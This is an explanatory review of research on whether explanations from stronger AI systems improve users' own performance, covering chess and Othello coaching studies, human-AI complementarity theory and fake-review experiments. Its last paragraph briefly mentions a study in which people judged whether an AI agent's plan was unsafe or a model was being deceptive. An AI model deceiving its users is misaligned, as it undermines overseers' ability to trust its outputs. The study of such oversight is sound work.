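# Can explanations from a stronger AI system improve the user's own performance?

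## The question and what counts as helping

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why a machine gave a particular answer. Most of its methods are meant for people who want to check a system or decide how far to trust it, such as a doctor weighing an automated diagnosis. A smaller body of work studies whether explanations from a machine that is better at a task than its user can improve the user's own ability.

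In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) asked whether explanations from a computer system that outperforms its user can improve the user's performance. They believed that nobody in their field had studied this before, and they tested it with beginner chess players.

"Improve" can mean that the user does better while they have the system's output (assisted performance), or that they do better later, on new cases, without the system (unassisted performance).

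### With the system and without it

A simple chess position shows how much a person's performance with help can differ from her performance without it. White has a king on f4 and a pawn on e3, Black has only a king, on e6, and it is White's turn. (Letters name the columns of the board from White's left, and numbers name the rows from White's side.) White can win by getting the pawn to the far end of the board, where it becomes a queen, but only by first moving the king to e4. Any other move lets Black draw. A beginner using a chess program sees e4 highlighted and plays the move, so her assisted performance on this position is perfect. The next day, playing without the program, she meets the same arrangement one column to the left. She pushes the pawn instead of moving the king, which lets Black draw.

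She didn't know why the white king belonged on e4. There it stands in front of its pawn, with one empty square between the kings and Black to move, so the black king has to step aside and let White through. Chess players call this "the opposition". The lit-up square applied only to the first board, but a sentence explaining the opposition might have helped her on the second.

The same thing can happen in real training. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani put more than 200 chess-club students through a 12-week programme on a custom app. All the students received automatic alerts at important positions, and one randomly chosen group could also press a button for more help. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, students with the button did better than the others in the training games but substantially worse when tested without AI.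 They improved by 30 percent over the programme, compared with 64 percent for students without the button. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the difference remained weeks after the training ended.

The button gave students explanations as well as moves. The platform's description, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, shows tips with the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. Having these explanations together with the answer did not protect the students' learning. But the study doesn't show that the button left anyone worse off than having no AI at all, because both groups had some help and both improved. The two percentages compare two ways of giving help.

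*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compares people who had an AI coach with people who had none, using Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. In one endgame puzzle, 111 people could talk to the coach while 100 others played alone. The coached players finished with an average of 27.26 of the 64 discs, and the others with 21.52. Everyone then played two related puzzles unaided. The coached players' lead shrank to a quarter of a disc, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.58 to +1.09, which excludes a lead anywhere near the original six discs. The coached players still rated their own success in the unaided games higher than the others rated theirs.

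The form of the coach's replies seems to matter, although the evidence is only correlational. Players did somewhat better afterwards if their coach more often described the state of the board (a correlation of 0.23) and somewhat worse if it more often named the best move (−0.24). Li and colleagues did not assign players to a kind of reply. The replies depended heavily on what players asked for, and people who try to think a position through may ask different questions.

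*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out what a clean test of lasting benefit requires. The paper is about fact-checking, but its conditions apply well to other tasks. The later test must come after a delay, exclude the system and anything equivalent, and use new cases so that people can't rely on remembered answers. The comparison group matters as much, because someone who practised with AI may do better than someone who didn't practise but worse than someone who spent the same hours practising alone. The Othello experiment used new cases but tested people in the same sitting, so it provides little evidence about what they would retain.

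### Better than the user, or better than both

Assisted performance also needs a baseline for comparison. Suppose a user working alone answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the system answers 90 correctly, and the user with access to the system answers 80 correctly.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call it human augmentation when a person does better with the system than alone. They reserve "synergy" for a pair that does better than either the person or the system alone, which other researchers call complementarity. The gain of 20 questions here is human augmentation, but it isn't synergy, because the pair did no better than the 90 the system would have scored alone.

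Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of losses, which in this example are just the shares of wrong answers:

$$L_{\text{together}} < \min(L_{\text{user}}, L_{\text{system}})$$

The pair's loss of 0.20 is below the user's 0.40 but above the system's 0.10, so the condition fails. They also point out that meeting the condition requires little. Two poor performers can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and it doesn't account for the time and effort the gain took.

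Which measure to use depends on why a person is involved. If the law or ethics requires a human decision, augmentation is a sensible aim. If nothing requires it, it is hard to justify using a pair that scores 80 when the system alone scores 90. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) looked back at studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy and found that in nearly all of them, the system alone was more accurate than the person with its help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87.0% of the time.

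Augmentation is almost automatic when the system is much stronger than the user. The user in the example can go from 60 to 90 by copying every answer, without understanding anything. To achieve complementarity, she must overrule the system on some of its 10 mistakes while accepting nearly all of its 90 correct answers. Theorists have worked out formal conditions for this, but a simple count shows why it is difficult. If her mistakes and the system's are independent, on her own she would be right on 6 of the 10 questions it gets wrong and wrong on 36 of the 90 it gets right. She would therefore be right in 6 of their 42 disagreements.

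If she follows her own judgement every time they disagree, her score falls back to 60. If she overruled the system only on the 6 questions where she is right and it is wrong, she would reach 96. She can beat 90 only if more than half of the answers she overrules are wrong, yet she is right in only one disagreement in seven. Her actual score is 80, so overruling the system lost her ten more correct answers than it gained.

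Assuming that her errors are independent of the system's may overstate how much she can help. Bansal and colleagues note that when the system is far more accurate, people's errors are more likely to include all of the system's errors, in which case the person can't correct any of them.

In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) where the AI alone outperformed people alone, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.74 standard deviations but worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In an update restricted to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again found that AI improved people's performance more when it was the stronger partner, and that on average the combination did not outperform the better of the two alone. These results measure performance while people had the AI available, so they don't show whether people learned anything.

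### What the user sees

A recommendation is the bare answer or move. An explanation, in the broad sense that fits most of the experiments, is anything else shown that bears on why the recommendation is right. Das and Chernova use the word more narrowly, following Upol Ehsan and colleagues. In their usage, an explanation exposes a system's inner workings, often in a form only experts can read, while a rationale gives reasons in ordinary language without revealing the workings. A beginner can do little with a value of 0.7 for a program's variable "PassedPawns", but she may be able to use a sentence about a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop.

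The kinds that researchers have tried look like this:

- Highlighted inputs: a program that judges whether a beer review is favourable colours the words that weighed most in its verdict.
- Examples: a trivia program shows the player earlier questions that influenced its guess.
- Confidence: the figure 62.7% appears under the button that the program recommends.
- Rationales: a program playing the road-crossing game Frogger comes with the sentence "I had to go forward to avoid the red vehicle."
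- Lines of play: in the endgame above, the program shows the white king going to e4, Black's to d6, White's to f5, Black's to e7 and White's to e5, and the learner can see Black being pushed back.
- Concepts taught by example: the learner solves a run of positions that all turn on one idea, such as the opposition, and nobody need put the idea into words.

Confidence is an awkward fit for this list because users can use it to judge whether an answer is right, but it gives them almost no information about why. Bansal and colleagues therefore showed it to everyone who had the system's help, including those who saw no other explanation, to test whether adding highlights or written reasons helped more than showing confidence alone.

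### When agreement is not help

An explanation can also make people agree with a system more often, but agreement is useful only when the system is right. Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The opposite error is underreliance, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes as failing to accept a correct prediction.

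When the system is strong, good results can easily hide overreliance. The user who copies all 100 answers scores 90, her best result so far, but she has also accepted every one of the system's mistakes. If the experimenter reported only average accuracy, an explanation that merely persuaded her to copy would look very successful. Reporting the cases where the system was right separately from those where it was wrong avoids this problem. When Bansal and colleagues did this, they found that explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

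Even then, not every shared mistake comes from the system. The user in the example would have got 4 of those 10 questions wrong by herself. Ferrario and colleagues therefore define appropriate reliance in terms of the person's initial judgement. Reliance is appropriate when someone who was wrong switches to the AI's correct answer, or when someone who was right ignores its incorrect one. To apply this definition, an experimenter has to know what people thought before they saw the recommendation.

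Writers on education often use "over-reliance" differently, to mean asking for help too often. The chess students who could request help with a button went from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the twelfth. Even when the program was right about the best move, students could lose the practice of looking for it themselves.

### Engines, ratings and winning chances

Much of the evidence comes from chess and from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. An engine is a program that plays these games. It searches through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and ranks the moves available now. A line is the sequence of moves it predicts for both sides.

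Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn a difference in points into an expected score. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the formula is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points predicts about 0.76 points per game, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. In December 2026 the world's top-rated player, Magnus Carlsen, stood at 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Engines have lists of their own. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other, put the engine Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Fischer Random, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position, and the developers of Stockfish measured a gain of up to 44 points for version 19. Subtracting 2804 from 4103 would be a mistake, because the engines earned their points against other engines and the two scales share no common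 zero. But nobody disputes who would win the match.

Engines can also estimate the probability that a given side will win from a position, which gives a simple way to score a human move. If a Go engine puts Black's chances at 62% after the engine's best move and at 55% after the move Black played, the human-AI gap for that move is 7 percentage points. A player whose average gap shrinks over the years is choosing moves that the engine rates closer to its own.

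Games suit this research mainly because an engine far stronger than any human can grade every move immediately, including moves made long after the help has stopped. In medicine, the correct answer may take months to emerge, or may never emerge. Das and Chernova had Stockfish rate all legal moves in a position and gave each choice a percentile, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, so they could measure progress even in games that a beginner lost. Li and colleagues wanted games that people learn quickly and that supply new puzzles built on the same idea. Chess appealed to Hamsa Bastani partly because it stays the same, whereas a general chatbot may change during a three-month study.

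In full games of chess and Go, researchers measure people against an engine's evaluations, which are better than any human's but are still estimates in most positions and occasionally wrong. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using endgames in Othello and Connect Four, where a computer can calculate the optimal move.

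## What theory says an explanation can add to a recommendation

In the example with 100 questions, the user could beat the system only if most of the answers she overruled were wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when the system is the more accurate of the two. They consider yes-or-no questions where she forms her own judgement, then sees the system's answer, and never departs from an answer on which the two agree. The pair's loss is then below both single losses exactly when

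$$\Pr(\text{she rightly overrules the system}) > \Pr(\text{she wrongly overrules the system})$$

When the user agrees with the system or defers to it, the pair's answer is the system's answer. The pair can therefore do better or worse than the system alone only when the user overrules it. An explanation shown with a strong system's recommendation can improve the pair's accuracy only by leading the user to correctly overrule the system more often or wrongly overrule it less often.

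Campagner and colleagues compared the condition with seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. In three studies, clinicians with AI help did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone, and the AI was not more accurate than the clinicians in any of the three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and clinicians overruled it wrongly more often than rightly (238 times to 202 in a study of knee scans). Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

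Their own counts from those four studies suggest instead that clinicians rejected the AI's wrong advice often enough but rarely accepted its corrections. Clinicians who started out right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 85% of the time or more, but those who started out wrong when the AI was right also kept theirs in most cases.

### Advice to someone who weighs it perfectly

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate what advice is worth from how well people use it. They define the value of a recommendation *A* to a user with information *H* as

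$$v(A \mid H) = L^*(H) - L^*(H, A)$$

where *L\** is the lowest average loss that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. This value is never negative, because someone who weighs evidence perfectly can ignore a worthless recommendation and decide as before. A recommendation may still mislead her in a particular case, but advice can't make her worse on average.

Combining two judgments can be very valuable even when neither is much use alone. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. Based on one alarm alone, the chance that the patient has the disease is only 6.5%. If both raise the alarm and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

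Real users lose some of this value. For squared error and a family of related losses, Amin and colleagues proved that

$$\text{gain from advice} = v(A \mid H) - \text{cost of misweighting}$$

The second term measures how far the user's decisions fall short of the best ones possible with the same information. If advice makes people's decisions worse on average, they must be weighing it badly.

One way to do so is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. A doctor reads a blood test, hears that an AI agrees with her, and feels doubly sure, although the AI used the same blood test. In the model of Amin and colleagues, the user and the system each average a set of equally noisy clues about an unknown number. The overlap is the share of the system's clues that the user already has. Suppose she has six clues, and her background knowledge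 is worth another six. The formulas then give these average squared errors, on a scale where background knowledge alone gives 1:

| | User alone | System alone | Pair, perfect weighing | Pair, overlap neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System has 3 clues, 2 of them also hers | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.483 | 0.507 |
| System has 9 clues, 6 of them also hers | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.449 |

With the weaker system, perfect weighing would gain her only 0.017, because she sees only the two averages and can't fully separate the one new clue from the two shared ones. Counting the shared clues twice loses her 0.024, so she does slightly worse than she would without the advice. The stronger system already has all the information she has, so she would do best to copy it. If she mixes in her own opinion, she does better than she did alone but worse than the system. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same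 ordering in their pooled experiments, although correlation neglect is only one of the habits that could produce it.

With these numbers, a user who neglects the overlap can't outperform both her own unaided judgment and the system alone if she already has more than three quarters of the system's clues. With any overlap, if systems keep improving while people keep making this mistake, the system alone eventually outperforms the user and system together. An explanation could reduce the mistake without adding any new facts. If it lists the tests behind a diagnosis, the doctor can see that the AI's agreement rests on a blood test she has already counted.

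*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that a user who weighs everything perfectly gains nothing from an explanation that a program computes from the facts of the case and its own prediction, provided she can see both. The explanation only repackages information she already has. Expecting such an explanation to help therefore means assuming that people fall short of this ideal. They may read the evidence poorly because reading it takes effort, or they may hold sound beliefs and still choose badly.

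How much an explanation can help depends on what people miss without it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task people do badly alone. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the gain therefore probably had little to do with which words were highlighted. In two experiments on judging whether product reviews were favourable, most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own judgements already captured, and they changed accuracy by at most 2 points.

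### Three ways to help an imperfect user

An explanation can expose the system's errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees the highlight has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

An explanation can also help the user add information that only she has. If a doctor learns that a program looked only at an X-ray, she knows that her patient's history may still change the answer. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *COMPLLLM* by training a language model to pick out findings in a radiologist's report that a vision program's risk score does not already reflect. The training rewards a finding by how much it raises the best achievable result over the score alone. Such an explanation is not meant to justify the recommendation. *Explaining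 and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) adds some evidence that this kind of information matters. AI models that had more of the information people lacked produced larger gains over people working alone.

Finally, an explanation can pass on a method. A player can apply the sentence about the opposition in the king-and-pawn endgame to positions the engine never analyzed. Fok and Weld also mention that if a model far outperforms people and its explanations convey the patterns it uses, people may apply those patterns to later cases themselves.

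These benefits change in different ways as the system gets stronger. The most a user can gain from seeing the system's errors shrinks as the system makes fewer of them. Suppose she spots every error, never rejects a correct answer, and solves 60% of the problems the system got wrong. If the system is 70% accurate, she adds 18 percentage points (0.6 × 30). At 90% she adds 6 points, and at 99% she adds 0.6. In practice she would add less, because the problems a very good system still gets wrong are likely to be hard for her too.

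Information that only the user holds also loses value, though not always all of it. As the system in the clue model gathers more clues at a constant overlap, it acquires more of the user's clues. Only the clues it can't access remain hers alone. A doctor at the bedside may notice things that no one has entered in a record, and a better program with the same inputs won't find them. In chess the whole position is on the board, so a player has very little to tell an engine, apart from practical matters such as her opponent being short of time.

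The benefit of teaching the user a method doesn't shrink as the system improves. A perfect system would have no errors to expose and might need no information from the user, but it would still choose moves that she doesn't understand. The further ahead of her it is, the more there is to learn. However, she may not be able to learn it, because some of the system's lead may come from calculation that no person could copy.

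### How rejecting answers can help or hurt

A larger calculation shows how the same explanation can improve on one system and drag down another. Suppose it leads the user to reject half of the system's errors and also 10% of its correct answers. Rejecting an answer means setting it aside and working the problem afresh, which may lead her back to the same answer. She gets 60% of the rejected problems right. Out of 1,000 problems:

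| | System 90% accurate | System 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers she accepts | 810 of 900 | 630 of 700 |
| Correct answers she rejects | 90 | 70 |
| Errors she rejects | 50 of 100 | 150 of 300 |
| Rejected problems she gets right | 0.6 × 140 = 84 | 0.6 × 220 = 132 |
| Pair's total | 894 (89.4%) | 762 (76.2%) |

In both columns, the explanation helps the user tell errors from correct answers, since she rejects errors at five times the rate she rejects correct answers. With the weaker system, the pair scores 6.2 points higher than the system alone. With the stronger one, she rejects 50 wrong answers and 90 correct ones. She fixes 30 of the wrong answers (60%) but spoils 36 of the correct ones (40%), so the pair scores 0.6 points lower than the system alone.

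If *a* is the system's accuracy, *d* the share of errors she rejects, *f* the share of correct answers she rejects and *h* her accuracy on rejected problems, the pair scores

$$a(1-f) + h\,[\,af + (1-a)d\,]$$

This exceeds *a* only if *h* is larger than the fraction of rejected answers that were correct. That fraction is 32% (70 of 220) for the weaker system and 64% (90 of 140) for the stronger one. Her 60% accuracy is therefore high enough with the weaker system but not with the stronger one. With everything else fixed, she would break even with a system that is about 88% accurate.

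The calculation assumes that she has the same 60% chance of solving a rejected problem whether the system got it right or wrong, which is generous to her. If her chance were only 30% on the problems the system got wrong, the pair would score 87.9% with the stronger system and 71.7% with the weaker one. The gain with the weaker system would shrink from 6.2 points to 1.7.

A better explanation would change the pair's score. If she rejected only 5% of the 90% system's correct answers, the pair would score 91.2%, but she needs some way to tell which answers to reject.

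### Answers the user can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations produce complementarity, where the user and system together outperform either alone, only to the extent that they let the user verify the answer. If she can't check a recommendation, she can either trust the system or solve the problem herself, so the pair scores the same as whichever one she relies on. If checking takes much less effort than solving, she can keep the right answers and solve only the problems the system got wrong.

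Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers "yes" and draws one. Finding a path may mean trying every corridor, while following one takes seconds. They compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick. Checking the drawn path can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because even if that path runs through a wall, another may exist.

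A poor adviser can be useful if its advice is easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, helped by an AI that is right 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, the pair's accuracy is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90, or 82%.

The same form of explanation can let a user check one answer but not another. When someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm "Ulm". Highlighting isn't enough to confirm a program's judgment of a film review. The program may wrongly call the review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, which is real evidence, even though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Sometimes the program instead gives a poor reason for a correct answer, and the user rejects the answer.

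Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Verifiability closely matched the outcomes, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were published. Experiments that vary how much effort checking takes are a stronger test.

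Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can improve decisions without confirming the answer. For example, a warning that a model is unreliable on a certain kind of case does not verify the answer, but it may prompt the user to make better use of what she knows. Fok and Weld themselves describe photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it makes mistakes there. So verifiability seems too strict a requirement. But a very strong system has few known weaknesses to warn about, so checking the answer itself becomes more important.

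Chess has both kinds of case. Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on d2 and a rook on d1. Black has a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and rooks on a8 and d8. An engine recommends that White's queen capture the rook on d8. A beginner may find this absurd, because Black's other rook can take the queen. In the engine's line, White's rook then recaptures on d8 and gives checkmate.

She can verify all of it using only the rules of chess. After the queen captures, Black is in check, the king has no safe square, and taking the queen is the only legal move. After White recaptures, Black has no legal move left. She might never have found the queen sacrifice, but checking it takes a few seconds. This explanation meets Fok and Weld's condition as long as the line covers every reply Black has, and here Black has only one.

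Now suppose the engine recommends giving up a bishop for a knight to weaken Black's pawns, a weakness that may matter only 30 moves later. It shows a line of three moves for each side, with only one reply by Black at each turn, and a slightly better evaluation at the end. If Black has 30 legal moves each time and White has one prepared answer to each, the user would have to go through 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, sequences to check every reply. Few if any of them end in checkmate, so she must also judge whether the final positions are good, which is the kind of judgement she needed help with.

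The recommended move also has to be better than the alternatives, which a line starting with that move doesn't show. Fok and Weld discuss a maze with three exits where the AI must name the nearest. They conjecture that drawing the path to the recommended exit won't help much, while drawing the shortest path to each exit will. Even then, the user has to trust that each path is the shortest. The chess equivalent is to show what happens after the move the player wanted to make. If it loses a knight in two moves, she can check that and learn why her idea fails, though she still can't confirm that the engine's move is best.

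An engine is almost never wrong about a two-move checkmate, so checking its move rarely leads to a better decision. But checking gives the user a reason to accept the move, and she can look for the same pattern, a king trapped behind its own pawns, in her next game.

### Knowledge the user has to bring

A user needs to know the rules of chess to check even the simple checkmate. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) states this dependence on prior knowledge as a theorem. The paper distinguishes three things a user might understand about a case: the right answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong. An explanation can help her predict the model's answer if she can't see it. Once she can see it, an explanation derived only from the model can't improve her understanding of the right answer or of whether the model is wrong, unless she already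 knows something about the task.

The proof assumes that the displayed answer is already the best the model can give. If so, nothing else in the model could correct that answer. An explanation drawn from the model then contains no independent evidence about the truth, and the user has to supply that evidence herself.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the point with an alien who sorts news articles by topic without understanding human language. The model labels an article "sports" and highlights "basketball". The alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols to that label, but it cannot judge whether the label is right. Its best policy is to accept every answer, so the alien and the model together can never do better than the model alone.

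The perfect user described by Guo and colleagues needs no explanation because she can extract everything from the facts herself. This alien is at the opposite extreme and can't use an explanation because it has nothing to compare one with. Explanations can help people who know enough to recognise a good reason but not enough to find it unaided. For example, an explanation can help a beginner who knows the rules of chess see the two-move checkmate, but probably not the long-term reason for exchanging a bishop for a knight.

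Knowledge of the task can also mislead. Chen and colleagues discuss a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that gives weight to the word "Chicago". The word is informative because the fake reviews in that collection were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A user may reasonably think that a city's name has nothing to do with honesty and reject the verdict, while another might learn something new about how people lie. As systems get stronger, a larger share of the reasons that look wrong to users will be good ones.

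In their experiments, Chen and colleagues found that people agreed with the model more often when the display hid the cues their intuitions relied on, and also when an explanation matched their intuitions. They acknowledge that these results support the importance of prior knowledge but don't directly test the theorem. The theorem also doesn't rule out useful explanations that draw on something besides the model. For example, a note that the model has been right 90% of the time when "Chicago" weighed heavily would give even the alien some information about the model's errors, because it comes from comparing past answers with the truth.

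### Is complementarity the right yardstick?

All of these conditions treat complementarity, where the pair outperforms both the person and the AI alone, as the goal. Ferrario and colleagues doubt that it should be. Researchers can establish complementarity only afterwards, once they know the correct answers, so a doctor with a patient in front of her can't use it to decide between her own judgment and the AI's. A better average can also hide a group of patients for whom the pair does worse. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) would likewise add accountability and people's own development to the assessment.

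The criticism applies most when the system is very strong. If the system makes no errors, its loss is zero and no pair can do better, so a user who always follows it makes no mistakes and still fails the test. Fok and Weld, who call complementarity the "holy grail", describe a similar case in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%. Following the AI when in doubt is plainly sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would judge reliance by which of the two the person could expect to do better, not by the outcome of a single case.

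Ferrario and colleagues respond to their own criticism of complementarity by giving it a more limited role. They start from computational reliabilism, the philosophical view that someone is justified in accepting a result if the process behind it is reliable. They treat a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a person and an AI form a reliable process. This evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient, and should be considered alongside other evidence, such as proper validation, training and monitoring.

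They also propose reporting the size and cost of the gain:

$$\text{net gain} = \min(L_{\text{user}}, L_{\text{system}}) - L_{\text{together}} - k \times \text{cost}$$

where *k* converts time or money into units of loss. In the example with the 70% system, the pair made 62 fewer errors per 1,000 problems than the system alone, and the user reworked 220 problems to achieve it. At five minutes each, that is about 18 minutes for every error avoided. A hospital might gladly pay this. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory that might not, because its examiner and its voice-recognition tool usually agree and each extra review delays other cases.

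This reply is useful to a patient or a judge deciding whether to accept a decision that a person and a machine made together. It is less useful for finding out whether the person learned anything, because complementarity measures only assisted performance. If a chess beginner learns the opposition from an engine, the measure leaves out every endgame she later plays correctly without it.

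## Experiments with the explanation on screen during the decision

Most experiments on explanations measure assisted performance. In many of the early ones, the system was far better than its users, so anything that made people agree with it more often would raise their scores.

### Fake hotel reviews and a quiz game

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers made up the fakes. The system was a simple program that added up a weight for each word, and it was right on 87% of the test reviews. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

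Some of the workers saw an explanation without the program's answer. Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights raised their accuracy slightly above the 51.1% people scored unaided. Showing them two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, did not significantly change their accuracy. The highlights may have helped only because everyone first saw three training examples. One was a fake review with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant described looking for the same pattern in later reviews.

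The answer itself helped much more:

| What workers saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review alone | 51.1% |
| The program's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The answer and shaded highlights | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the program is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The best result, 74.6%, came from workers who saw no explanation, only the program's answer and one sentence about its accuracy. Even so, Bansal and colleagues later listed it in a table of studies on explanations.

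The highlights seem to have worked much as that sentence did. Workers who saw them followed the program 78.7% of the time. The program was right on 87% of reviews, and with only two possible answers, anyone who rejected a wrong answer was right. A worker who followed the program on a random 78.7% of reviews would therefore score 0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13%, or 71.2%. The real workers scored 72.5%, so nearly all of their accuracy can be explained by how often they agreed with a good program, and very little by knowing when it was wrong. Highlighting random words also raised agreement, but only to 73.4%.

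The accuracy statement improved workers' performance even when it was false. Lai and Tan told some workers that the program was right only 50% of the time, and these workers still did better than those who got no figure. The advantage disappeared when the message added that this meant 5 times out of 10.

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, compared novices with people who knew the game well at Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear a question word by word, hardest clues first, and interrupt when they think they know the answer. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong interruption loses five. Each player played with a program that searched Wikipedia and old questions for the closest match and updated its guesses every four words. Programs of this type had beaten top trivia players.

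The screen could show the program's ten best guesses with scores, the passages that supported its top guess, and highlights on the words in the question that matched those passages. The researchers switched each aid on and off at random. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts and 600 from 30 novices, and estimated how much each aid helped after adjusting for player skill and question difficulty.

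Highlights helped the experts most, while the supporting passages helped the novices most. Having both helped experts further but not novices, perhaps because the novices had too much to read. One question described an essay by a man who had refused to pay a poll tax. Three experts who saw a passage about Thoreau's refusal answered "Civil Disobedience" before the halfway point. Without the passage, no expert got it until 72% of the way through the question.

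Novices playing without help waited much longer than experts before interrupting. With the program's help, they interrupted about as early as the experts did but were still less accurate. Experts tended to ignore the program's bad guesses, while novices were too trusting. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that a user needs some knowledge of the task to judge an explanation. However, three experts rejected the correct guess "Copernicus", possibly because the supporting passage said that a preface to his book "was not actually by him".

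The comparison group got no help from the computer, so the results mix the benefit of an explanation with the benefit of seeing a likely answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber also did not report the program's accuracy on the study's questions, so readers cannot tell whether the players and the program together did better than the program would have done alone.

### Systems about as accurate as their users

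The hotel review experiments show that when a system is much stronger than its users, explanations that only persuade them can easily be mistaken for ones that inform them. Bansal and colleagues dealt with this by choosing questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. A user then gains almost nothing by copying the system and has to catch some of its mistakes to do well.

The researchers used beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). In pilot studies, people working alone judged 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly. The researchers then picked 50 reviews of each kind so that the system was right on 84% of them. On 20 LSAT questions, people scored 67% and the system 65%. Each condition had about 100 participants. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they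 couldn't reach by copying the system's answers.

Everyone who had the system's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation of the answer, and others saw arguments for the two most likely answers. An "adaptive" version showed arguments for both answers only when the system was less confident than usual. The researchers also tested explanations that a person had prepared, because people in the pilot had complained about poor explanations.

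On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when an explanation was added. On all three tasks, people with the system's help did better than either people or the system alone. But no kind of explanation did significantly better than showing only the answer and confidence, and explanations prepared by a person did no better than automatic ones.

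The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Most people could easily spot those mistakes. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and the researchers suggest that seeing obvious errors made them more cautious.

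Participants rarely used the explanations to check the system's reasoning. The researchers sorted 409 written answers about how participants had used the system. Only 17 mentioned checking its reasoning this way, while 90 mentioned using the system's confidence.

Bansal and colleagues argued that if explanations don't help equal partners do better together than either does alone, explanations are even less likely to help when one partner is much stronger. This argument is reasonable for complementarity, but it doesn't rule out augmentation. Agreeing with the system more often lowers the user's accuracy when the system is wrong and raises it when the system is right, and a stronger system is wrong less often.

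*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off using judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer among three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order and without confidence figures, to discourage people from just picking the answer Sonnet rated most likely.

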